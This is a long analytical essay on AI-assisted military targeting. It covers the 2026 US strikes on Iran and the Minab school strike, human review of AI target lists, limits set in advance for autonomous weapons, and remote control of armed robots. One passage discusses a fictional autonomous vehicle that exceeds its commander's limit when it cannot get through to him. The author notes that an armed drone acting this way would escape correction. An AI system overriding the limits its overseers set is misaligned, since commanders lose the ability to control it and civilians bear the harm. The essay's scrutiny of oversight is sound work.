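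The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average.

This doesn't mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to decide. An army can review targets in advance, and several people can work at once. The time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the time they have, divided by the number of targets. For 1,000 targets:

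| Reviewers working at any moment | Time per target if they have 24 hours | Time per target if they have three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.6 hours |

The three days are a guess, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that staff had "a matter of days" to assess and approve the targets because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before. With 50 reviewers, that would be enough time for a serious check.

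Each target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, who do different jobs, so extra imagery specialists do not give a lawyer more time. The stage with the fewest people therefore limits how quickly targets can be reviewed. A single commander who had to approve every target personally would have had four minutes for each, even working three days without sleep. In practice commanders probably approve many targets as a group.

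The US military also had specialists who mapped the civilians around a target and suggested ways to strike it with less risk to them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent. US Central Command, which ran the attack on Iran, went from ten specialists to one. One person working 12 hours a day for three days could have given each of 1,000 targets about two minutes, compared with about 22 minutes for a team of ten.

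*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an account by Bloomberg journalists, reports that the specialists were not part of the planning. Software had reduced the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, while the military had cut the staff who might have objected to a target.

Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but puts no explicit limit on where in the kill chain the military may use AI. Hegseth's statement can therefore be true whether a commander spends an hour on a target or signs a list of 200.

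### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media said at least 168 children died.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. The main American intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

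An American analyst noticed the change as early as 2019, almost seven years before the attack, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the database used for targeting. The correction never reached anyone who approved the strike.

Staff entered the site into Maven with the old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it. According to The New Indian Express, they remained highly confident that it was a military site.

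Reviews like these protect civilians only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. If five people each have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a wrong target, independently of one another, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But if all five rely on the same database entry, they will tend to be wrong together, and five reviews are hardly better than one.

It is less clear why nobody noticed the playground. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, which is older but shows the football pitch. The officials may have used a poorer image, or the reported age may be wrong.

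### Competing accounts of the strike

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who described it anonymously to Bloomberg. They blamed a combination of outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule, the cuts to the civilian-harm teams, and too much reliance on Maven. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though the officials did not know why.

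Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faulty intelligence. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to expect more of a tool than the contract promises.

Both accounts can be right. If Maven was never supposed to check the age of its data, it did not malfunction. But staff who believed it checked would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was current, just as Skitka's students missed events when their computer gave no prompt. This would be automation bias even though the software never recommended anything that contradicted its data.

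President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike, and said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. That is hard to believe, because officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, as the rule of precaution requires, and that this "went beyond negligence". The US government says that it does not target civilians.

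More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 12 March to ask whether a human had verified the target and at what point people review AI output. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* quotes their letter. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation.

It is uncertain whether the strike would have happened without AI. Outdated database entries can also mislead people who do not use AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA picked the wrong building and databases that should have prevented the attack did not list the embassy's current address. But planners might not have attempted 1,000 targets in a day without software to organise them, and with a shorter list someone might have looked at the school's walls.

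The haste was also a choice, because the school and the base next door were fixed sites. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under President Biden, distinguished between errors in the middle of a battle and a rush to hit targets planned in advance, according to NDTV.

The military responded partly by using more software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg story, reports dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and follows stricter procedures for refreshing old targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

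Using software to compare dates and maps is a sensible change because it does not tire. But the same habit could return if staff assume that a target without a flag must be safe. Maven also cannot correct the official database, so somebody still has to act on the warning.

The article on The Cove suggests procedures that would give a reviewer something specific to check. Before a strike, the commander would have to name the model, its confidence score and the source of its data. A lawyer would ask whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI". A second officer would have to approve strikes that put civilians at greater risk. At Minab, the question about independence might not have helped, because the database contained the same mistake as the software. Asking for the date of the newest image would have been more useful, provided somebody was ready to remove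 the target if the image was from 2019.

### The hearing in September

Congress's bipartisan Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers software that supports human decisions as well as autonomous weapons, and lists the erosion of meaningful human control among the concerns.

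Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions shaped by AI. The witnesses were from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the University of Massachusetts and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None were from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the members did not hear the case for the software from the people who run it.

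Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses, told O'Connor that the military uses the systems in Iran mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with winning. Someone who approves or rejects individual targets can't correct that, because the campaign could have been a bad idea even if all 13,000 targets were lawful and accurate.

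The Pentagon's critics and some of its former officials partly agree about whether human approval is a real check. The introduction to Schneider's interview with Horowitz describes generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones. But the directive covers weapons, so its senior review of autonomous weapons does not apply to software that only recommends targets to people.

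### Mistakes without machines

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues for human judgment by describing a time when his own failed. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) recounts the twentieth hour of a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

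Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he wants a person to keep the decision. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers can use context and behaviour to tell which, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He does not expect more data to fix this.

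His argument about streets is persuasive, and it fits the base-rate arithmetic, since a street has many civilians and few targets. But his own story is awkward evidence for it, because he had experienced soldiers, several sources of information and the kind of context he thinks machines lack, and he still got it wrong. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which matters to anyone worried about a responsibility gap but did not make his soldiers any safer.

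A worse example supports the reply that people make the same mistakes without machines. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone destroyed a white Toyota that its crew believed was carrying explosives for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group that distributed food. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* lists ten dead civilians, seven of them children. Central Command first said it was confident it had hit the target and cited secondary explosions as evidence of a bomb. The Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks later.

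The Americans had followed the car for about eight hours, so they had far more time than any Patriot crew. The Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the staff had decided that Ahmadi was a terrorist, the containers he loaded into his car, which probably held water, looked to them like explosives.

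The Kabul strike weakens the claim that a person is a reliable safeguard, but it does not show that a machine would have done better. Software trained on the same analysts' judgments of suspicious behaviour might have flagged the same car. Researchers would need to compare how often people alone, software alone and people using software make mistakes in similar conditions. Armies have not published such figures, and they often do not know how many of their strikes hit the wrong people.

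After the Kabul drone strike, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, partly so that someone outside the group that believed in a target would review it. By 2026 these reviews were routine, though never mandatory. Hegseth cut the teams, and none of their members reviewed the school in Minab.

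## Replacing approval of each shot with limits set in advance

If the people who approve individual targets have too little time or information to catch mistakes, an army can instead have a commander decide in advance what kind of target a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The weapon then selects its own targets within those limits, with no human in the loop to approve each engagement. Britain's 2022 policy counts such limits as a form of human involvement, and the Pentagon's directive calls for weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended.

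The order for the truck-hunting drone might be to attack up to two army trucks on the depot road between the bridge and the quarry, from midnight to 1 a.m., and to return if anyone is on foot near the target.

In the ICRC's view, each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a decision after that. Before giving the order, the commander must therefore judge whether every strike the drone might make would be lawful, allowing for any changes they could reasonably foresee. Lawyers disagree about when the attack begins, but if it began only when the drone recognised a truck, the law would require a judgment at a moment when nobody was making one.

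### What each limit needs

A limit on the type of target depends on what the drone's sensors can measure. The software compares a shape, a heat pattern or a movement with a stored profile, so the commander has to know what else would match the profile and how darkness or rain affects the comparison. A profile can work well at sea. The ICRC describes a weapon that looks for the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of enemy submarine, a combination that a merchant ship is unlikely to match. It contrasts this with a weapon that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers and could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A profile also doesn't show who owns a vehicle, so an old army truck still matches after a farmer buys it. Enemies who learn the profile can disguise their trucks or put out decoys.

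A limit on area works only if the commander knows who else is inside the area and the drone can locate itself accurately. Maps may not show that refugees started using the depot road yesterday. If the enemy sends false satellite navigation signals that shift the drone's estimated position by 3 km, the drone may follow its programmed limits but be on the wrong road. Harm can also spread beyond the boundary, for example if a burning truck brings down a power line that supplies a hospital.

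A time limit is the easiest limit to program, since it needs only a clock. It is harder to estimate how long the commander's information will stay true. For example, civilians may fill a road by six in the morning that was empty at midnight. Mines without a time limit can kill people long after a war ends. A 1907 treaty required some naval mines to become harmless once the side that laid them lost control of them. If an autonomous weapon cannot be switched off remotely, the ICRC wants it to destroy or disable itself, with a backup in case the first mechanism fails.

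A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a repeated mistake. If the software mistakes a baker's van for an army truck, it will probably misidentify the baker's other vans too. The cap does not protect the first van, and it is hard to apply to a group of drones. Twenty drones with a cap of two attacks each could hit 40 vehicles unless they keep a shared count over a radio link. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions has a similar cap. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one can detect and engage a single target and meets other conditions, such as being able to destroy itself.

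Finally, the order can set conditions under which the drone must stop or ask the operator. This works only if the drone can detect those conditions. A camera may pick out a person walking beside a truck at night but miss someone asleep under it. Some conditions are also hard to define. The ICRC notes that countries disagree about what a white flag means, with France and Belgium treating it as surrender and the United States and Canada as a wish to negotiate. Asking the operator requires a radio link, so the order must also specify what the drone does if the link is lost or nobody answers. If the drone asks too often, the operator will again be approving nearly every target.

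The Geneva expert group's December working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It would also have barred weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters, including through learning, without human intervention.

### How many mistakes to expect

Some of these limits have effects that a commander can estimate. Suppose there are 2 civilian trucks per square kilometre, the drone searches 10 square kilometres, and the software has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking each civilian truck for a target. If the drone checks every truck once and has enough missiles, the expected number of wrongful engagements is:

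2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.4

On such missions, the drone would wrongly attack an average of 0.4 civilian trucks per flight, and about 33 per cent of flights would include at least one wrongful attack. If the commander limits the search to 1 square kilometre, the average falls to 0.04 per flight and the chance of at least one wrongful attack falls to 4 per cent.

The table compares this with having a reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the software's mistakes, as in the earlier example of false alerts. In the last row, the drone stays over the smaller area for an hour while ten more civilian trucks drive in.

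| Set-up | Civilian trucks checked | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km², no approval | 20 | 0.4 |
| 10 km², a person approves each target | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 km², no approval | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 km², a person approves each target | 2 | 0.008 |
| 1 km² for an hour, no approval | 12 | 0.24 |

A drone confined to the small area with no one approving its targets makes half as many mistakes as one that searches the large area with a reviewer. A tight limit can therefore protect civilians better than a fairly good human check, and using both is better still. But the drone loses most of this benefit if it waits in the small area for an hour, so a limit on area is of little use without a limit on time.

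The drone also finds fewer targets in the smaller area. If five army trucks are spread evenly over the 10 square kilometres, it will usually find only one there, or none. To find all five, the army has to search the other nine square kilometres too, which raises the expected number of mistakes back to 0.4. Shrinking the area makes each successful attack safer for civilians only if the commander knows roughly where the army trucks are. That information goes out of date quickly, because a truck driving at 50 km/h can be 8 km away ten minutes after a scout reports it.

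A cap on attacks has a similar weakness. Suppose there is one army truck in the 10 square kilometres, the software recognises it 95 per cent of the time, and the drone has a single missile that it fires at the first match. The chance of hitting a civilian truck drops from 33 per cent to about 18 per cent, because the drone will often find the army truck first. If the army truck has already left, the chance returns to 33 per cent.

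These figures all assume a 2 per cent error rate, which would have to come from tests. If the true rate on this road at night is 10 per cent, the expected number of mistakes is five times as high. Cutting the search area to a tenth of its size reduces expected mistakes by nine tenths whatever the error rate, so a commander who doubts the test results has a good reason to keep the area small.

### The tanks that scatter

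Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade selects a tank formation as the target for a swarm, but the formation scatters before the swarm reaches it. The weapon was semi-autonomous at launch because the brigade had selected a specific target group. According to Just Security, though, a search for single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment that went into selecting the group.

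The scouts' report was 20 minutes old at launch. If the flight takes another 10 minutes and the tanks drive at 20 km/h, each tank could be anywhere within 10 km of where the scouts saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. With 2 civilian trucks per square kilometre, the drones might check 628 trucks. Even if the software mistook only one truck in 1,000 for a tank, the expected number of wrongful engagements would be 0.63. If the commander had limited the search to within 2 km of the sighting, the drones would check about 25 trucks and the expected number would fall to 0.025, but they would probably miss most of the tanks.

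Attacking a different enemy tank from the one the scouts saw would often be lawful, because a tank is a military objective by nature. But the commander weighed the risk to civilians of attacking a formation in the open, and a tank may since have taken cover against a farmhouse. Friendly tanks may also have entered the area.

The commander could state in the original order what the drones should do if the tanks disperse. They could return without attacking, which is safe but loses the chance to attack. They could send back video so that an operator can select new targets, if the link still works. Or the commander could authorise them to attack any enemy tank within a stated area until a stated time. That last order would make the swarm an autonomous weapon, which normally needs senior approval before anyone fields it. But the commander would at least clearly have chosen to attack any enemy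 tank in the area, whereas the commander's responsibility in Just Security's version is uncertain.

Just Security calls for the Pentagon to clarify the definition of a specific target group for cases like this. The Pentagon could treat the selection as expired once the group breaks up or a set number of minutes has passed, but an enemy who knew the rule could avoid an attack by scattering early.

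### The operator's veto

An army can also keep a person on the loop with a veto over each attack. The main difference from requiring approval is that the drone attacks even if the operator is distracted or the radio fails, unless its makers have programmed it to stop when it loses contact. A drone that needs approval holds its fire in both cases.

Whether a veto comes in time depends largely on how far the drone is from its target when it selects it. Suppose the operator needs 2 seconds to notice the alert and 20 seconds to judge the truck, and the command then takes 3 seconds to reach the drone and turn it away. In those 25 seconds, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 700 metres. If its software recognises the truck from 1 km away, as Ukrainian guidance software does on average, the operator has 11 seconds to spare. If it recognises the truck only at 300 metres, the drone hits after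 11 seconds, and the operator would have to veto the attack without having properly looked at the target.

An operator who expects this could veto every attack as soon as the alert appears, but the drone would almost never hit anything. Engineers could instead make the drone circle for 30 seconds before it dives. The delay matters little when the target is a parked truck, but a moving one might escape.

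A veto that comes too late to stop one mistaken attack can still prevent the next. If a drone carries two missiles and the first hits a civilian van, the operator can recall it before it fires the second. This safeguard works better if the order also requires the drone to wait a few minutes between attacks, so that the operator has time to look at the damage. A late veto doesn't help with a swarm whose drones all dive at once.

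### Meaningful human command

Some researchers argue that commanders should treat autonomous machines more like subordinates, whom they direct without watching every move. In *Meaningful human command*, an early use of the term, Devitt (2023) argues that people cannot reason carefully at the speed of a fast weapon, or stay attentive to a slow one such as an undersea drone that travels for weeks. She proposes that they do the careful reasoning beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive".

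She took the idea from medicine. In an advance care directive, people record which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would record which actions an autonomous system may take in various situations. Before signing, the commander would get to know the system through exercises and simulations, slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones so that a person could follow each decision.

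The medical comparison has weaknesses. Unlike patients, who accept risks to their own bodies, commanders accept risks to other people. When something happens that a patient's directive doesn't cover, a doctor can ask the family or work out what the patient would have wanted, but a drone can only follow its programming. Devitt proposes a method for writing such directives but does not say which limits a weapon should have.

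*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal for AI agents in general. Software would check each of an agent's acts against legal rules written in advance, and each agent would be tied to an identified person or organisation. That could make it easier to find out who was responsible for a drone's attack. But the software would not stop the attack if the drone's camera had misidentified the truck, because it would be applying the rules to the wrong facts.

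Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues go further than Devitt in *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026). They base their version on mission command, a philosophy with Prussian roots that many Western armies follow. Commanders explain the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the risks they accept, and their subordinates work out how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control, the standard that many critics of autonomous weapons prefer, ties machines to constant supervision, which cancels much of the benefit of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack.

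In a fictional example of this approach, a ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks a route with partial cover from three the vehicle offers, and tells it to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, adding 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message asking about the detour, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through.

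Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show, and for an ambulance it probably is, because waiting could cost the soldier's life. The same behaviour would be alarming in an armed drone. If the drone was ordered to stay within 1 square kilometre but followed a truck beyond the boundary because it could not reach the commander, the limit would have failed when nobody could correct the drone. The American directive requires a weapon to break off or seek further input in that situation, and the Geneva draft's rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters implies a similar restriction. So the proposal needs to distinguish limits a machine may exceed when the purpose seems to justify it from limits it may never exceed. A weapon should presumably never exceed its limits on target type, area, time and number of attacks, but it could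 choose its own route.

Hepworth and colleagues also have a deeper disagreement with the ICRC, about predictability. They want to shape the machine's decisions with constraints and preferences similar to those a commander works under, rather than try to predict everything it will do, which they say may be impossible. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose effects the commander cannot sufficiently predict is like firing blind. Hard limits strict enough to make any possible outcome acceptable could reconcile the two positions, but the machine would then have much less of the initiative that Hepworth and colleagues want.

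They also concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not carry over to machines. A commander can be confident that a vehicle will perform, but the vehicle does not trust the commander or understand the mission as a soldier would. Their evidence is an invented scenario in which the vehicle makes a sensible choice. This illustrates their argument but does not show how often a real vehicle would make such a choice.

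### Procedures for the unit

Unlike the material above, the procedures for Australian units in the article on The Cove cover what a junior officer should do before launching a drone. They are meant for a commander with 90 seconds to judge a strike recommended by software. Besides the commander's spoken checks, the lawyer's questions and the second officer's approval, they include a review after each strike and flags on recommendations that came from an ally's system, a recently updated model or data of unknown origin.

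Some of these would suit limits set in advance quite well, and there would be more time to carry them out. Under The Cove's model, a flag only leads to more paperwork and a closer review afterwards. A unit planning a mission could also respond by shrinking the search area until it had tested the updated software. A second officer might have to sign any order above a certain area or duration. The lawyer's last question, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?", would be more useful to a commander who had another hour.

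The reviews might matter most, because they could eventually replace the assumed 2 per cent error rate with a measured one. They would record the model, its confidence and how staff had verified the target, and headquarters would combine the records from many units. This would only work if units could find out what their drones hit, which is often difficult behind enemy lines.

### Approving targets nobody has seen

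The main objection to limits set in advance is that the commander approves targets nobody has seen. When the drone attacks a truck at half past midnight, the commander has approved only a description, a stretch of road and an hour. If something happens that the commander did not anticipate, such as soldiers using their trucks to evacuate a village, nobody is there to notice.

Supporters reply that armies already fight this way with artillery and homing missiles. Sensor-fused munitions, which scan the ground as they fall and fire at vehicles they detect, are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, and armies have used them for decades.

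The artillery comparison only partly works, because an artillery crew knows where the shell should land and can ask who is likely to be there. The ICRC made a similar point in November, contrasting autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Homing missiles are a closer comparison, if the crew has good reason to think only the intended target will be in view. A drone that searches 500 metres of road for ten minutes, just after a scout has reported army trucks there, is similar. A drone that roams 300 square kilometres for a day has little in common with a homing missile but resembles a Harpy, which searches a wide area for radars.

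Mines are the oldest weapons that work within limits set in advance, and their history is discouraging. States first tried to make landmines safer with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long they could stay active. Most then decided these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines remained legal. A drone with a camera and a one-hour limit should be far more discriminating than a mine, but the history of mines suggests that limits are more likely to be adequate for weapons that attack tanks than for those that attack people.

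Even where the limits are tight, the ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone with a working radio link could destroy the same target, and its pilot could check for civilians first, the law may require the commander to use the piloted drone instead.

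## Crewed, remotely driven and optionally crewed vehicles

An operator's location affects how well they can check a target before firing. They can sit inside the armed vehicle, drive it by radio from a shelter, or direct it from another vehicle.

The Department of Defense applies its directive to armed vehicles in all of these arrangements, but not to unarmed ones. For example, the directive does not cover a self-driving supply truck unless it is fitted with a computer-aimed gun.

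| Where the person sits | Needs a radio link to approve a shot? | Danger to the person | What limits the person's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | No | High | Little time, fear, a poor view from inside armour |
| At a remote station | Yes | Low, unless the enemy finds the station | Delay, a narrow camera view, jamming |
| In a crewed vehicle that leads unmanned ones | Yes, but over a shorter distance | Moderate | Some delay and jamming, and divided attention |

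Some vehicles can operate in more than one of these modes. The US Army originally named its replacement for the Bradley infantry vehicle the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle, because it wanted commanders to be able to send the vehicle out without a crew. In 2022 the manufacturer Sikorsky flew a Black Hawk helicopter with nobody aboard. Leaving the crew behind protects them, but then nobody can approve a shot if the enemy jams the radio, and jamming is often heaviest on the missions that are most dangerous for a crew.

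### A crew beside an automatic weapon

A crewed vehicle can carry a weapon that fires without a human in the loop, as tanks with active protection systems do. Israeli tanks have used one such system, Trophy, in combat since 2011, and the US Army has fitted it to some of its Abrams tanks. Trophy's radar detects an incoming rocket, a computer calculates whether it will hit, and if so a launcher fires a burst of metal at it. The crew, who sit a metre or two from the weapon, do not choose its targets.

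A tank can have a human in the loop for one weapon and on the loop for another. While the gunner decides whether to fire the cannon at a truck, the protection system may already be shooting at a rocket approaching from the other side.

The directive does not name tank protection systems, but they fit its exemption for supervised weapons in the local defence of crewed vehicles, because an incoming rocket is materiel and an urgent threat. A system that also fired a machine gun at the soldier who launched the rocket would not qualify, because the soldier is not materiel.

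The rule is looser when the vehicle has no crew. The exemption for weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles also requires supervision and materiel targets, but it does not mention local defence or urgent attacks. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, who said that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" because almost any weapon in enemy territory could count as defending the vehicle that carries it. A robot dog carrying supplies and an automatic cannon might wander near a tank formation and start fighting it without any senior official having approved the weapon. Pentagon lawyers might well read "defending" more narrowly.

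### Control delay

A remote driver sees the vehicle's surroundings after a delay, because a computer must compress the camera's picture, a radio must send it, and another computer must unpack and display it. The driver's commands then take time to travel back to the vehicle. Engineers call the total time that the equipment adds *control delay* or *latency*.

Distance adds almost nothing to the delay over a direct radio link, because a signal covers 20 km in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Most of the delay comes from processing the video and sharing a crowded radio channel. A geostationary satellite, however, is about 36,000 km up, so the picture travels 72,000 km to reach the driver and the command travels 72,000 km back. That takes 0.48 seconds before any processing. This is why the US Air Force has usually had a crew near the runway take off and land its Reaper drones by direct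 radio, while a crew in the United States flew the rest of the mission by satellite.

Control delay lengthens a remotely driven vehicle's stopping distance. Suppose a driver at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, sees a ditch, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle travels 10 metres before the brakes engage and another 10 while it slows to a stop. Half a second of control delay increases the total from 20 metres to 25. To stop within 20 metres with that delay, a remote driver would have to drive no faster than about 31 km/h, or 26 km/h if the delay were a full second.

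Steering suffers more, because the driver keeps correcting errors that may already have changed. In a simple model, the vehicle is off its line by a distance *y*, and the driver steers so that the error shrinks at a rate *k* times its size. But the driver is acting on a position that is *τ* seconds old:

rate of change of y(t) = −k × y(t − τ)

The vehicle returns smoothly to its line if k × τ is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots and weaves before settling, and above 1.57 each swing is wider than the last. For a driver sitting in the vehicle with a *k* of 1 per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, k × τ is 0.3 and the steering is smooth. A control delay of 0.5 seconds raises k × τ to 0.8, so the vehicle weaves before settling. A delay of 1.5 seconds raises it to 1.8, and the swings grow until the vehicle runs off the road.

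The driver can avoid this by correcting more gently, which lowers *k*, but then has to drive more slowly to stay on a narrow track. Real drivers also learn to look ahead and anticipate, so they do somewhat better than the model. A varying delay is probably harder to handle than a steady one, since the driver cannot learn how far ahead to steer.

Experiments show that delays of a fraction of a second impair control. In 1993 Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had people move a cursor to a target with a mouse. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, people took 64 per cent longer and made 214 per cent more errors than with almost no delay. In a 2007 review of research on remotely operated robots, Jessie Chen and colleagues reported that a delay of about 170 milliseconds worsened people's control of a simulated car. The review also found that operators tend to give up continuous control when the delay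 exceeds about a second. They make a small movement, wait to see what happened, and then make another. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had observed the same habit in the 1960s in people using remote mechanical arms. This method works, but it makes a vehicle easy to hit because the vehicle keeps stopping.

Delay matters much less for approving a target than for driving or aiming by hand. If an operator needs 20 seconds to judge whether a truck is carrying shells, half a second of delay adds 2.5 per cent to that time. Aiming a gun by hand is harder with the same delay, because a truck crossing the screen at 50 km/h moves 7 metres in half a second. An army can therefore avoid most of the harm from delay by having software drive and aim, while a person still approves every shot.

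### The Uran-9 in Syria

In Syria, Russia tested the Uran-9, a tracked robot of about ten tonnes with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. Its operators controlled it by radio from a truck. At a 2018 conference in St Petersburg, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, gave an unusually frank account of the results.

The operators were supposed to control the robot from up to 3 km away, but among low buildings the link reached only 300 to 500 metres. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The sensors picked out targets at no more than 2 km instead of the expected 6 km. The cannon fired late six times and failed completely once, the running gear needed repairs in the field, and the robot could not shoot accurately while moving.

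At 500 metres, the operators' truck was within range of most weapons on the battlefield, so the remote crew had lost much of the safety that was the reason for using a robot. Waiting is a sensible response to a short loss of link, but during those 90-minute breaks a ten-tonne robot standing still in front of the enemy would be an easy target.

Anisimov concluded that robots of this kind would not be able to carry out ordinary combat missions for another 10 to 15 years. The Russian military reportedly still accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019, after its manufacturer said it had fixed the faults. The trial provides little evidence about human judgment over targets, because the operators made those decisions throughout. They struggled because they often could not see the target or control the gun.

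### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has had more success with smaller, cheaper machines and simpler jobs. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) cites an analysis by retired US Army colonel Dave Rowland and retired command sergeant major Brian Hester, who point to Ukraine's use of ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. They note that most of these robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy.

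Remote driving has a clear advantage for carrying supplies. Small drones watch the roads behind the front and attack almost anything that moves, so a soldier who drives ammunition forward may be killed. A remote operator can stay in a cellar and send another vehicle if the first is lost. Control delay also matters less at walking pace, since a vehicle moving at 5 km/h travels only about 70 centimetres in half a second. Many Ukrainian operators use Starlink, whose satellites orbit at about 550 km, so the signal's trip up and down adds only a few milliseconds each way.

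Some of the robots carry weapons. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones. In late 2025 another unit said that a robot with a heavy machine gun had held a position for 45 days, with breaks for maintenance and reloading. Units have reasons to publicise such successes and keep quiet about failures, so these accounts show what is possible but not how well the robots usually perform.

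According to Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, in July 2025 it sent a robot packed with explosives against a Russian dugout, and then a second one. The soldiers inside held up a piece of cardboard saying they wanted to surrender. The operators held back the second robot's explosion, and a drone led the men to Ukrainian lines. A person in a distant shelter could understand a sign that nobody had planned for, and critics of autonomous weapons worry most about this kind of case. A robot that continued to its target after losing its link would have killed the men.

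### Robots led from another vehicle

The US Army wanted its robots to work alongside armoured units, steered by soldiers in a crewed vehicle a little way behind. Maj. Cory Wallace, who led the project for the Army, said the enemy would then meet robots before people, and commanders would gain time to decide (U.S. Army, *Soldiers to operate armed robotic vehicles from upgraded Bradleys*). In the plan for the first experiment, each control vehicle, a modified Bradley, would carry a driver, a gunner and four soldiers in the back to operate two robots armed with machine guns.

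Each robot had two operators, or three people counting the driver and gunner. The fan-out, or number of vehicles one person can control, was therefore one half.

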